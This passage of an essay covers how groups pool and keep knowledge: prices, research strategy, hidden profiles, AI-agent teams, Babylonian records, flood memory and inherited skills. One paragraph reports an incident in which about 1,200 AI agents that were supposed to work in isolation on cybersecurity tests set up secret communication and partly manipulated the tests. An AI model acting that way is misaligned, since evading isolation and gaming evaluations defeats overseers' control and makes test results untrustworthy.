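The calculation assumes that holders die independently. If all three belong to the same family, an epidemic could kill them together. A group can also lose track of who knows what, so a remedy may go unused even though someone who knows it lives nearby.

### What prices convey

Shipmates and spouses can ask one another questions, but most people in a large economy never meet. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let them use one another's knowledge. He was arguing against central planning. Finding the best use of resources would be only a matter of calculation if a planner had all the relevant facts, but nobody ever does, because many of them concern a particular time and place. A shipper, for example, may know that a certain vessel is about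 to sail half empty.

Hayek's main example is tin, whose price rises if a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Manufacturers then use less tin, makers of substitutes produce more, and other mines dig poorer ore. All of them respond to the shortage, though hardly any know what caused it.

A price doesn't show why it changed, and the cause can matter a great deal to a planner. If the price of stone doubles, a council can't tell from the price alone whether a quarry is exhausted or its workers are on strike, and only an exhausted quarry would be a good reason to redesign a wall. Prices also leave out harm to things that nobody owns or trades. People not yet born can't bid, though the prices of long-lived assets may partly reflect what later buyers will want.

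Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz identified another limit in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that anyone knew, nobody could profit from investigating further, so nobody would pay to do it. People therefore have a reason to gather information only if prices leave some of it out.

### Which method should researchers try?

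Researchers often have to divide their work before anyone knows which approach will succeed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community may do better if some members pursue an approach that everyone considers less promising.

A small version of his model has ten researchers and two methods for solving one problem. Method A gains 0.10 in its chance of success from each of its first five workers, and 0.01 from each further one. Method B gains 0.06 and 0.01. The methods succeed or fail independently, so if their chances are a and b, the chance that at least one works is

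1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

If everyone chooses the better method, the chance of success is 0.55. The best possible split puts five people on each method and raises the chance to 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.65. But five researchers then need some reason to work on the worse method.

Kitcher suggested that ambition could give researchers a reason to choose an unpopular method, because there is less competition for credit on it. If everyone working on a successful method shares the credit equally, each person's expected credit is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

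| Workers on A | Workers on B | Chance that at least one works | Expected credit per person on A | Expected credit per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.055 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.100 | 0.060 |

When all ten are on A, one of them can gain by moving to B. After that, nobody gains by moving. A split with two people on B is also stable, but if three are on B, one of them would gain by returning to A. So if people follow their self-interest, one or two end up on B, and the chance of success rises to about 0.57 or 0.59. That is better than if everyone chose A, but well below 0.65.

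Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) examines a different incentive, the rule that whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, however close their rivals were. Strevens argued that this rule suits problems for which a second success would benefit society little. It directs more effort to the more promising approaches than rewarding every success would.

This could go too far if researchers still share credit equally within each method. Suppose that when both methods work, each is equally likely to be first. One person moving to B would then expect credit of 0.06 × (1 − 0.54/2), or about 0.044, against 0.055 for staying on A with everyone else. Nobody would move, and the chance of success would return to 0.55. A better incentive is to have researchers join one at a time and reward each for what they add to the overall chance of success. The first five would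 join A. The sixth would add 0.01 there but 0.03 on B, so they would join B, as would the remaining four. In practice, though, what each researcher adds is very hard to measure.

Communication can also push everyone towards the same method. Kevin Zollman showed this with simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated researchers repeatedly choose between two options, such as two medical treatments, and test whichever currently looks better. They learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with.

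Suppose an established treatment works half the time and a new one works 51% of the time. In ten trials, the new treatment has about a 35% chance of succeeding four times or fewer, which would make it look worse than the established one. If everyone sees such an unlucky run, they may all abandon the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If researchers see only their neighbours' results, the bad news spreads slowly and someone is more likely to keep testing. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups found the better option more often than densely connected ones, but took longer.

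*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases where learning is hard, for instance because the options are very similar or there is little data. With easier problems, full communication is just as accurate and faster. Hutchins, who simulated communities of neural networks, also concluded that more communication is not always better. So there is some reason to keep research teams apart at first, mainly when the evidence is noisy and the decision can wait. This may suit a town choosing a flood defence for the next century, but not one with a leaking dam to repair.

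A less drastic way to preserve independence is for people to write down their judgements before they see anyone else's. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that review research. It would suit a human committee too. Independence matters for the same reason when groups average their forecasts.

### Discussions that leave out the decisive facts

People often fail to pool what they know even when they share an aim. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In a hidden profile, the best option is clear from all the facts together, but each member's share of the facts favours a worse one.

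For example, three engineers are choosing a site for a reservoir. They all know two advantages of the northern site. The southern site has three equally important advantages, but each engineer knows a different one. Each of them therefore sees two points for the north and one for the south, although together they know three for the south and only two for the north.

Discussion would solve the problem if every fact came up. Suppose each engineer mentions each fact they know with probability 0.5. A fact all three know has an 87.5% chance of coming up (1 − 0.5^3), but a fact only one knows has a 50% chance. All three southern advantages come up only one time in eight. The engineers can therefore miss the better site even if no one is biased or secretive.

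Real groups have trouble pooling what their members know separately. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites a review of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups discussed much more shared than unique information. Groups with hidden profiles, in which the facts needed to identify the best option were split among members, were about eight times less likely to find that option than groups whose members had all the facts. People may also judge a fact differently depending on which option they already prefer, which can make the problem worse. Transactive memory, or knowing who has access to which information, is a partial remedy.

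The experiments don't show how often real committees go wrong, because researchers deliberately arrange the facts so that everyone's first impression is mistaken. In many real decisions, the facts that only one person knows will support the same choice as the facts everyone knows, so leaving them out does little harm.

### Is there a general group intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a general intelligence factor. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar pattern among groups. In two studies, 699 people worked on a variety of tasks in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first study a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. This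 factor was only weakly related to members' individual intelligence. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took more equal turns in conversation.

Credé and Howardson (2017) re-examined the data and found that a general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. In three new studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (2017) found that individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups and that equal turn-taking didn't help. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then analysed 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They found a robust general factor and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

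The larger dataset supports Woolley's side on whether the factor exists, but its cause is still disputed. That dispute may not matter much for long-term planning, because the studies looked at small groups working briefly on tasks researchers had set. A navigation team can be reliable because its organisation suits navigation, whether or not its members would be good at brainstorming.

### Better reasoners or better organisation?

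When a group does badly, it may need more capable members or a better way of using the ones it has. These explanations are hard to separate in studies of people, because researchers can't make a committee's members more capable while keeping everything else the same. Working with AI agents, Han changed only the agents' ability by replacing their language model with a stronger one. In other trials, Han kept the model and changed the rules for sharing evidence, checking reports, updating a common record and presenting it to the agent that makes the final decision.

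One task had 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each with a clue that narrowed down the answer. Copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each transcribed a few cards. A rule checked each transcription against the original card and added the valid ones to a shared table, which a final agent used to choose an answer. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, received the same cards and the same number of calls, but no checked table. Over 50 trials, the group of small models beat the larger model by 58 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 44 to 72).

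Han also varied how many of the cards the small models covered between them.

| Cards given out | Decisive clues covered | Trials in which the table settled the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 agents, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 agents, 4 cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agents in the lower rows also read more cards, so the gains come from more reading as well as better sharing. The middle row shows that a group can rule out the wrong answers without every clue, as long as it has enough of them in one place.

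Checking the reports also mattered. When some of the reports in the pool were faulty, small models that used the checking rule always answered correctly, while models that only reasoned repeatedly over the same pool never did. When several reports repeated the same wrong clue, small models that checked scored 68 points higher than the larger model. Comparing a doubtful report with the original evidence made accuracy 50 points higher than checking only that the report had the right format.

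In another set of simulations, some agents had an incentive to lie. Inspecting 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%, about 14 points higher than that of a group whose agents had better private information but no inspections. But if inspectors couldn't tell false reports from true ones, even severe penalties made no difference. These agents followed programmed strategies. Real language models that Han tested in a similar role reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so inspections had no dishonesty to reduce.

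Stronger models sometimes did not need organisation. Han gave three of them the raw material for tasks where the rules had helped weaker models. The rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 considerably and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat, but they added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could do the same work without them. In a separate test, a trained program selected relevant passages better than a hand-written rule did. Presenting the same passages as a structured record instead of in order, however, lowered accuracy by about seven points.

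The tests of the stronger models used only ten paired trials per task, and even stronger models, which would probably make more of the rules redundant, were already available when Han published. Han also designed the tasks artificially around particular failures, so the results show that organisation can matter more than ability but not how often it does. In the card task, the original card was also available for checking, whereas a council with a disputed report of a flood in its grandparents' time usually has no original to check.

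Han imposed the organisation from outside, but AI agents can also organise themselves, and a good division of labour makes a group more capable whatever its aims. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation on OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the tasks. Together they achieved things they probably could not have done separately, and they put some of their joint effort into manipulating the tests.

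Han's distinction seems to apply to people too. A capable person can do without organisation when they have all the evidence and only have to work out what it means. With three good bearings and enough time, a skilled navigator can plot the ship's position alone. Organisation helps when the evidence is scattered, or when someone has to check doubtful reports against their source. Skill can't make up for an observation that nobody made or passed on, so even an excellent engineer may be unable to tell a town exactly how high its river rose 300 years ago.

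## How do records reveal dangers and patterns longer than a lifetime?

A town can know how high a river rose 300 years ago only if someone measured it and others kept the measurement readable. Such records can reveal patterns longer than a lifetime, but only if people use them. Babylonian astronomers regularly used observations up to 83 years old to predict the movements of the planets. By contrast, founders of villages in what is now the Czech Republic seem to have taken catastrophic floods into account for only about a generation.

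### Six centuries of night watches

The Astronomical Diaries are clay tablets on which scribes in Babylon recorded what they saw in the sky each night. The oldest surviving Diary covers 652 BCE and the latest 61 BCE. *Keeping Watch in Babylon* (Haubold, Steele and Stevens) puts the number of tablets at about 1,000. A typical Diary covers six or seven months (Gray 2009, *A Study of Babylonian Goal-Year Planetary Astronomy*). It gives the dates on which the Moon and planets passed certain reference stars, and on which each planet appeared, disappeared or seemed to stand still. At the end of each month the scribes added the prices of staple goods, the level of the river and any news, which in one early entry included the hatching of a three-footed bird.

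The scribes worked for Babylon's Esagila temple and carried on while Persians, Macedonians and Parthians conquered the city in turn. They described events in short, standard phrases and recorded when they had not seen something themselves. If cloud hid a planet, they entered an expected date with the remark "I did not watch". If Venus was already high in the sky when they first saw it on the 18th, they noted that it should have been visible from the 16th.

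Some of these expected dates probably came from the scribes' own predictions. Gray found surviving predictions for nine unobserved events, and the dates agree for eight of them. Ossendrijver and Waerzeggers (2025), in *Babylonian Astro-Historiography of the Late First Millennium BCE*, suggest that the scribes wanted a complete series because any gap in the record would later leave a gap in their predictions. Filling gaps this way can carry an old error into a new forecast, but the scribes' remarks let later readers tell an estimate from an observation.

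### Predicting a planet from an old tablet

Seen from Earth, each planet nearly repeats its movements after a certain number of years. Babylonian scribes used these cycles to predict the planets' movements, a technique historians call the Goal-Year method. To predict what Saturn would do in a coming year, the goal year, they looked up what it had done 59 years before. Steele (2007), in *Astronomical Diaries and Related Texts from Babylonia*, explains that Saturn becomes visible again after passing behind the Sun roughly every 13 months, each time about a third of a zodiac sign further along. After 59 years, it reappears on about the same calendar date and in about the same part of the sky.

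The method works because 57 Saturn cycles take almost as long as 730 Babylonian months. Saturn returns to the same position relative to the Sun every 378.09 days on average, so 57 returns take about 21,551 days. The Babylonian calendar used lunar months, which average 29.53 days, so 730 of them take about 21,557 days. An event involving Saturn and the Sun therefore recurs about six days before 730 months have passed.

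The scribes also had to allow for their calendar. A Babylonian year had 12 months, and the Babylonians added a thirteenth in seven years out of every 19 to keep the calendar in step with the seasons. Fifty-nine years could therefore contain either 729 or 730 months. When they contained 729, Saturn's event fell one calendar month later than before.

One surviving set of tablets shows the whole procedure. A Diary records that Saturn rose at sunset on the 18th day of the ninth month of the year that began in 264 BCE. Scribes copied this into a Goal-Year Text, a tablet that collected the old observations needed to make predictions for one future year. The almanac for the year that began in 205 BCE predicts the same event for the 13th day of the tenth month. The scribes moved the date forward by a month and back by five days.

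Mars and Jupiter each needed two periods, one for events that depend on the planet's position relative to the Sun, such as its first appearance, and one for the dates when it passed the reference stars. Gray used modern calculations of the planets' positions to find the usual correction for each period and how often an event fell close to the corrected date.

| Planet | Event | Years back | Usual correction | Within 1 day | Within 3 days |
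|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Appearances and standstills | 46 | −1 day | 99% | 100% |
| Mercury | Passing a star | 46 | −1 day | 99% | 100% |
| Venus | Appearances and standstills | 8 | −3 days | 99% | 100% |
| Venus | Passing a star | 8 | −1 day | 92% | 97% |
| Mars | Appearances and standstills | 79 | +6 days | 83% | 96% |
| Mars | Passing a star | 47 | +14 days | 76% | 86% |
| Jupiter | Appearances and standstills | 71 | +1 day | 94% | 100% |
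| Jupiter | Passing a star | 83 | −7 days | 55% | 67% |
| Saturn | Appearances and standstills | 59 | −6 days | 99% | 100% |
| Saturn | Passing a star | 59 | −15 days | 32% | 52% |

The poor figures for Saturn passing a star look worse than they are, because Saturn moves on average only about half a degree in 15 days, the apparent width of the Moon. Its distance above or below the star also recurred almost exactly.

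A scribe who started work at 20 would have been 103 before he could compare his own observations of Jupiter 83 years apart, so only an archive could reveal or test a period that long. Scribes could also have calculated longer periods from shorter ones. One tablet gives periods for Mercury of 13 years minus three days and 46 years minus one day. Subtracting one 13-year period from three 46-year periods gives 125 years, and the corrections cancel, since 3 × (−1) − (−3) = 0. The same tablet lists a period of exactly 125 years, which the scribes could have worked out this way without 125 years of observations. Modern calculation gives a correction of two to four days instead of zero, so this method would have been slightly inaccurate.

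The scribes dropped some poor periods over time, including six years for Mercury and 15 for Mars. But several of the best periods already appear in the earliest texts, so the texts don't clearly show steady improvement. Gray also cannot explain why the scribes used a 47-year period to predict Mars passing a star, when the 79-year period predicted the dates about as well and the distances better.

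### Did the scribes really do this?

Because the planets' regularity alone doesn't prove that the almanacs came from old observations, Gray compared predictions in surviving almanacs with the corresponding entries in Goal-Year Texts. The distance between planet and star was identical in 48 of 64 pairs and clearly different in only seven. In all 16 pairs that gave dates for Mars passing a star, the almanac's date was 15 to 17 days later than the old record's, close to the 14 days that modern calculation suggests. A wider comparison of 268 records showed that the scribes changed the month where the calendar required it and left it alone elsewhere, with one exception that was probably due to a late observation.

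The evidence for appearances and standstills is messier. The differences in Saturn's 13 pairs range from 13 days earlier to 28 days later. These comparisons are also between one tablet and another, so they are better evidence of how the scribes made their predictions than of how often the predictions came true.

They also reveal some copying errors. One almanac for the year that began in 111 BCE puts Mars in Leo instead of Libra, which has a similar cuneiform sign, and changes the 2nd of a month to the 20th. A Goal-Year Text for the same year places Mercury one cubit from a star, while an older tablet and the year's other almanac both say four cubits. Historians can catch these mistakes because scribes copied the same information onto several tablets, and a careful scribe presumably could have caught them the same way.

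### Why the archive stayed in use

The scribes had more immediate reasons to watch Jupiter than helping astronomers 83 years later. Their title was "scribe of *Enūma Anu Enlil*", after a collection of 6,000 to 7,000 omens that linked events in the sky and the weather to the fate of the king or the country. Some texts also describe rituals for averting a bad omen, so advance warning was valuable to anyone who believed in omens. Gray thinks the Diaries probably grew out of a wish to predict ominous events. Interpreting omens for the king later became less important, but from the fifth century BCE people began to want personal horoscopes, and the almanacs seem to contain everything needed to cast one.

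The omens were worthless as forecasts, but they gave people a reason to keep consulting the archive. They also let each generation get something from its own work, so it didn't need to care about distant successors. The scribes drew on records from much further back than they planned ahead. They could have used Jupiter's position in one year to help predict its position 83 years later, but each almanac covered just one year.

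A long archive can also support bad theories. Ossendrijver and Waerzeggers describe a tablet that lists eclipses and planetary positions alongside famines, deaths and a military campaign in the late seventh century BCE. They think a later scholar probably combined two sets of old records to see what the sky had looked like during important events. There were so many celestial events and calamities that some were bound to coincide, and the scholar had no statistical test to rule out chance.

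After the fourth century BCE the scribes developed mathematical methods that could predict a long series of events from one starting date and position. They also kept using the Goal-Year method, which needed an old record for every prediction. Gray found that dates in the almanacs rarely matched those in the mathematical tables, so the almanac writers were still using old records. Steele (2025) notes that historians disagree about whether Babylonian astronomy had theories or merely fitted numbers to data. Either approach can predict planets, because their cycles hardly change over centuries. Records of old floods are a less reliable guide to future ones, because a river's behaviour can change.

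The archive was vulnerable because few people could read it. The scribes went on writing in Akkadian and Sumerian signs long after most people around them spoke Aramaic, and some astrological tablets carry a warning that only "another one who knows" may see them. The last datable cuneiform texts come from the late first century CE. Thousands of tablets survived in the ground, but once the last readers had died, no one could use them until scholars deciphered cuneiform in the nineteenth century. Some of the knowledge survived because Greek astronomers had adopted it. Ptolemy used Babylonian observations in the *Almagest*, his treatise on astronomy, and wrote that he had records going back to the eighth century BCE.

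### Villages that moved uphill and back

People have a reason to consult old records of the planets every year, but not old records of extreme floods. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked for signs that people remembered floods anyway. They chose seven extreme floods of the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845, nearly all larger than a once-a-century flood. They identified 1,293 towns and villages founded up to 25 years before one of these floods or up to 50 years after, and measured how high each stood above the nearest watercourse.

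In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years, they built new settlements at about the earlier height again, and the researchers found no further trend over the following two generations. They conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses, and that inherited knowledge of distant disasters is a myth.

To see whether founders cared about water, the researchers also had a computer place imaginary villages at random on still-unoccupied land, 99 times for each period. Real villages were nearly always on lower ground than the imaginary ones, but a smaller share of them stood in flood zones. People evidently wanted to live near water and had some idea of where not to build.

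The study's weak point is its comparison between regions. It used the Vltava basin as the test area and the rest of the present-day Czech Republic as the control. If the floods caused the move uphill, it should have happened mainly in the test area, but new settlements in the control area moved uphill even more. Fanta and colleagues reply that many of the seven floods also struck the control area. That is plausible, since later research, discussed below, found severe floods across much of Europe in 1342. But then the study has no unflooded region to show where people would have built without the floods.

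The results for flood zones are also less clear than those for height. Among the 252 settlements in valleys with a mapped flood zone, those founded before floods and those founded after did not differ overall. The share of new settlements in flood zones grew over the centuries in the periods before floods, but stayed level or fell slightly in the periods after them. Each flood may have made people somewhat more cautious again during a building boom, but the pattern is more complicated than a simple retreat and return.

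### Forgetting the flood, or accepting it?

Fanta and colleagues recognise that founders may have remembered the floods and decided that the low site was still worth the risk. Suppose a severe flood would cost a household ten years' income and has a 1 in 150 chance of happening each year. The average yearly loss is then about 24 days' income. Carrying water uphill for an extra hour a day would take about 36 ten-hour working days a year. If we ignore the danger to life, a family that remembered the flood perfectly could still sensibly build by the river.

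This doesn't explain why the villages first moved uphill. If the odds and costs stayed the same, a family with perfect memory would choose the same site five years after a flood as 40 years after. The study also found no continued downhill trend among new settlements in the third and fourth generations, which would be expected if founders had taken the safest land and left the low ground to latecomers.

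So something probably did fade, though it may have been fear of floods rather than knowledge of them. The researchers suggest that a warning passed on by word of mouth loses the emotion an eyewitness feels. The height at which founders settled above a river can't show whether they had never heard of a flood or had heard of one and weren't frightened. Letters or charters in which they discussed the risk would be better evidence.

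Historians know about the floods partly from chronicles. But a founder had no particular reason to consult a chronicle, and one that mentioned a flood would rarely have shown which fields the water covered. According to Fanta and colleagues, systematic flood records came only with land-use planning, mostly in the twentieth century.

### Sixteen floods remembered as one

Historians can sometimes recover what communities have forgotten. In Central Europe, the Magdalena Flood of July 1342 has long been famous as the largest of the last thousand years. Kiss, Viglione and colleagues (2026) found in *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* that it was one of 16 major floods in Europe between late 1341 and 1343. Three others were comparably rare, including one in February 1342 that swept away Prague's stone bridge.

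The researchers collected more than 1,000 entries from chronicles, charters, accounts, letters and a weather diary. They discarded those they considered unreliable and gave priority to sources written at the time, which account for 77% of their flood entries. Every flood in the series has at least one contemporary source, and over 70% have several independent kinds of source. They graded each flood as notable, great or extraordinary, using evidence such as how far the water reached up a known landmark. On this scale, 1342 had more great and extraordinary floods than any other year in seven centuries, and 1343 came third.

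They estimate that the four largest floods were of a size that comes once in 500 to 1,000 years. These figures rest on expert judgement, since riverbeds have changed too much for direct comparison with modern water levels. The figures also apply to particular places, so such floods are more frequent across a whole region. If 60 rivers flooded independently, one of them would have a 500-year flood about every eight years, though four within two years would still be remarkable.

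The series matters because flood planners usually rely on recent decades and on isolated floods from the past. The simple arithmetic of a 1-in-150 flood also treats each year as unaffected by the one before. *The Flood of the Millennium That Wasn't a Single Flood*, a summary from TU Wien, which led the project, warns that floods, unlike lottery wins, are not independent events. New defences can take decades to build, so a second flood within months may strike before the first one's damage is repaired. Kiss and colleagues think volcanic eruptions and shrinking Arctic sea ice may have contributed to the series, but say a direct causal explanation isn't yet possible. That makes it hard to estimate how likely such a series is today.

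People remembered only one flood out of 16, the Magdalena Flood, perhaps partly because towns in the German lands carved flood marks and put up plaques after it, apparently for the first time in large numbers. Nobody set up a mark in Prague for the February flood. This explanation fits the evidence but is hard to test, because a flood that impressed people more would have left both more marks and more memories. Chroniclers may also have treated later floods as a continuation of the first disaster.

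The builders of Prague's Charles Bridge learned from the flood of 1342, which destroyed the previous bridge. They gave the new one higher and wider arches, and pointed piers to break up ice. People crossing it benefit from that experience without knowing anything about the flood. But a town council couldn't learn from the bridge that four extraordinary floods might come within two years. Someone had to go back to the archives to find that out.

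### A song and a stone

Some warnings have worked without an archive. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, people used stories and songs to pass on the memory of a tsunami, or *smong* in the local language, that killed many islanders in 1907, and the lesson to run to the hills after a strong earthquake. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues (2006), in *Smong*, report that the tsunami of December 2004 reached the north of the island within about ten minutes of the shaking, but only seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people died. Everyone they interviewed knew about the 1907 tsunami and what to do.

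Simeulue also had hills close to the shore, so the warning wasn't the only reason people survived, but it suited its purpose very well. People could follow it without reading anything or waiting for an official. The earthquake was the signal to run, and smaller earthquakes gave people occasions to retell the story. Running uphill is also only a brief inconvenience if no wave comes, whereas moving a village away from its river is a daily burden. And only 97 years had passed, so a survivor could have told a grandchild who was still alive in 2004, which means the case doesn't show that a song can preserve a warning for 500 years.

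In the Japanese hamlet of Aneyoshi, a stone put up after a tsunami in 1933 carries a warning not to build below it. The residents obeyed, and the tsunami of 2011 stopped short of their houses. Many similar stones stand elsewhere along the same coast, and people had built below some of them. Aneyoshi had suffered devastating tsunamis in both 1896 and 1933, so some of the people who first obeyed the stone may not have needed its warning. Later residents needed it because they had seen neither tsunami.

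The song and the stone both give instructions, while readers of a chronicle that records only that the water was terrible have to work out for themselves what to do. But the song and the stone are so simple that neither contains enough evidence for anyone to revise its instructions if the coast changes.

### Records that nobody should need

Buried nuclear waste is a harder problem because it can stay dangerous for many thousands of years, and a successful burial leaves people no reminder of the danger. Engineers design deep repositories to be safe without anyone looking after them, so records are mainly meant to keep people from drilling into the waste by accident and to let them make informed decisions about the site.

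The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency studied how to preserve records of nuclear waste repositories between 2011 and 2018. It concluded that no single method is enough and recommended combining several, including archives, markers at the site, continued monitoring and local traditions. It proposed a short Key Information File for each repository, written for ordinary readers in a common format, with copies kept in different places. A larger set of essential records would hold the technical detail. The short file is useful because a large archive may survive in full and still be useless to anyone without specialist training.

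Copies protect records against fire, war and the closure of an institution, and a common format lets someone who has learned to read one file understand the others. Babylon's archive had both, but it still became unreadable once nobody was training new readers. The scribes trained successors as long as somebody wanted almanacs and horoscopes. A waste archive has no such customers, so its keepers would have to create occasions for using it, for instance by having each new generation of staff answer questions from the files and rewrite whatever they can't understand.

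It also helps if decision-makers don't have to remember that a record exists. A company that wants to drill in the year 2300 is unlikely to search for a nuclear archive, just as someone founding a village in 1400 was unlikely to look up the flood of 1342. The office that issues drilling permits could be required to check the archive first, and the office that approves new houses could be required to check old flood levels.

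## Can inherited practices prepare people for a future nobody foresaw?

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people can pass on an effective practice without understanding why each step matters. His example is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide and is the staple food in parts of the Amazon. Tukanoan cooks grate the roots, wash them, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide does its damage over years. A cook who skipped the tedious steps might therefore never connect a later illness with her cooking.

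Manioc processing is an example of cumulative culture, meaning skills and practices that people have improved over generations beyond what one person could invent. Learners copy what already works. Some make mistakes or try something new, and later learners tend to copy whichever versions seem to succeed. A practice can improve this way for centuries without anyone intending it, but it can also deteriorate.

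### A faster wheel

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether a design can improve without its makers understanding it better. At a laboratory in Lille, students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass starts. Students took turns in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the settings and speeds of the previous student's last two. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

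The average speed on the final try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. Scores on the prediction test hardly changed, going from 4.6 to 4.5 out of ten. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Many of the theories covered only one of the two factors that affect a wheel's speed. Students who inherited such a theory understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

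*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and found the same general trends. But it says the experiment does not rule out causal reasoning, since it records what people do with the weights and not what they think. Researchers who ran a version in Lyon concluded that individual technical reasoning does contribute. The Lille students also concentrated on arrangements that were likely to help, rather than moving weights at random. So the wheel probably improved as people tested a series of ideas, most of them incomplete.

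The wheel also gave its verdict in about half a minute. Rice farmers wait months to learn whether a change has worked.

### The water temples of Bali

Balinese farmers who share an irrigation canal belong to an association called a subak. Groups of subaks share water temples, where their representatives agree when to plant. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing showed in *Priests and Programmers* (1991) that these schedules balance pest control against water supply. If neighbouring subaks harvest together and then leave their fields fallow, rats, insects and plant diseases cannot move to a neighbouring crop. But if too many subaks flood their fields in the same week, the river cannot supply them all.

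Lansing and the economist John Miller (2005) reduced the problem to a game between one upstream and one downstream farmer. If the two plant at different times, pests destroy the same share of each crop. If they plant together, a water shortage destroys part of the downstream crop but none of the upstream crop, because the upstream farmer takes water first. The downstream farmer therefore prefers planting together only if pests would destroy more than the shortage would. If pests would destroy 30% and the shortage 20%, both farmers prefer to plant together. If the shortage would destroy 40%, the upstream farmer has a reason to give up some water, because otherwise the downstream farmer will plant at another time and both will lose crops to pests.

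Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer (1993) also simulated 172 subaks along two rivers. Each started with a random schedule, then repeatedly copied the schedule of whichever neighbour had the best harvest. Harvests rose, and subaks with matching schedules soon formed clusters that resembled the real temple groups. A good system for a whole valley can therefore emerge from local copying. It is less certain that Bali's system emerged this way, because some scholars give its kings a larger role. Temple members also do some ordinary planning when they meet to discuss the coming season.

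In the 1970s the Indonesian government, wanting more rice, pressed farmers to grow new, faster-ripening varieties and to plant as often as they could, regardless of the temples' schedules. Harvests rose at first, but then water deliveries became chaotic and pests multiplied in fields that no longer lay fallow together. Officials had assumed the temples were purely religious institutions and did not realize that their schedules coordinated irrigation and helped control pests. By the mid-1980s many farmers had returned to the temple schedules while keeping the new rice. The Asian Development Bank, which had financed an irrigation project that bypassed the temples, acknowledged in 1988 that failing to appreciate the traditional system had been costly.

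The new schedules came with new varieties and chemicals, and pests also devastated rice elsewhere in Indonesia in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from overriding the temples. But the farmers could go back to the old system because the interruption had been short and people still knew how to run it.

### How many learners a skill needs

A skill can decline even if nobody interferes with it and everyone tries to learn from the best person available. Henrich modeled this decline mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) and illustrated the model with an archery school in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). A grandmaster who scores 150 on a test trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. The best graduate becomes the next grandmaster and trains the next class, so the school's future depends on that graduate's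 skill and hardly at all on the typical graduate's.

The copying loss, α, is how far the most common result falls below the master's score, here 120 points. The spread, β, measures how much learners' results vary, here 20 points. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The best of N results from this curve is, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the most common one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since the most common result is α below the old master, the new master differs from the old one by an average of

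−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

In every class, students' skill levels vary around their master's in the same way, so this is also the change in average skill from one generation to the next.

With 1,000 novices, the best graduate scores about 30 + 20 × (0.577 + 6.908), or 180, and the school improves. With only ten novices, the best graduate scores about 88, and the best in the next class scores about 25. The archers in the small school have the same talent and start with the same teacher, but there are too few of them for one to be likely to do exceptionally well.

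Skill stays level when the expression equals zero, which happens when

N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The break-even number of learners is about 616 if α/β is 7 and about 4,550 if it is 9. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in multiples of β.

| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.21 | −2.21 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
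| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |

A group that shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000 will keep improving the easier skill but lose the harder one. Extra learners bring diminishing returns, since doubling their number adds only 0.69β to the change in skill per generation. Raising α/β by one multiplies the number of learners needed to maintain a skill by 2.7.

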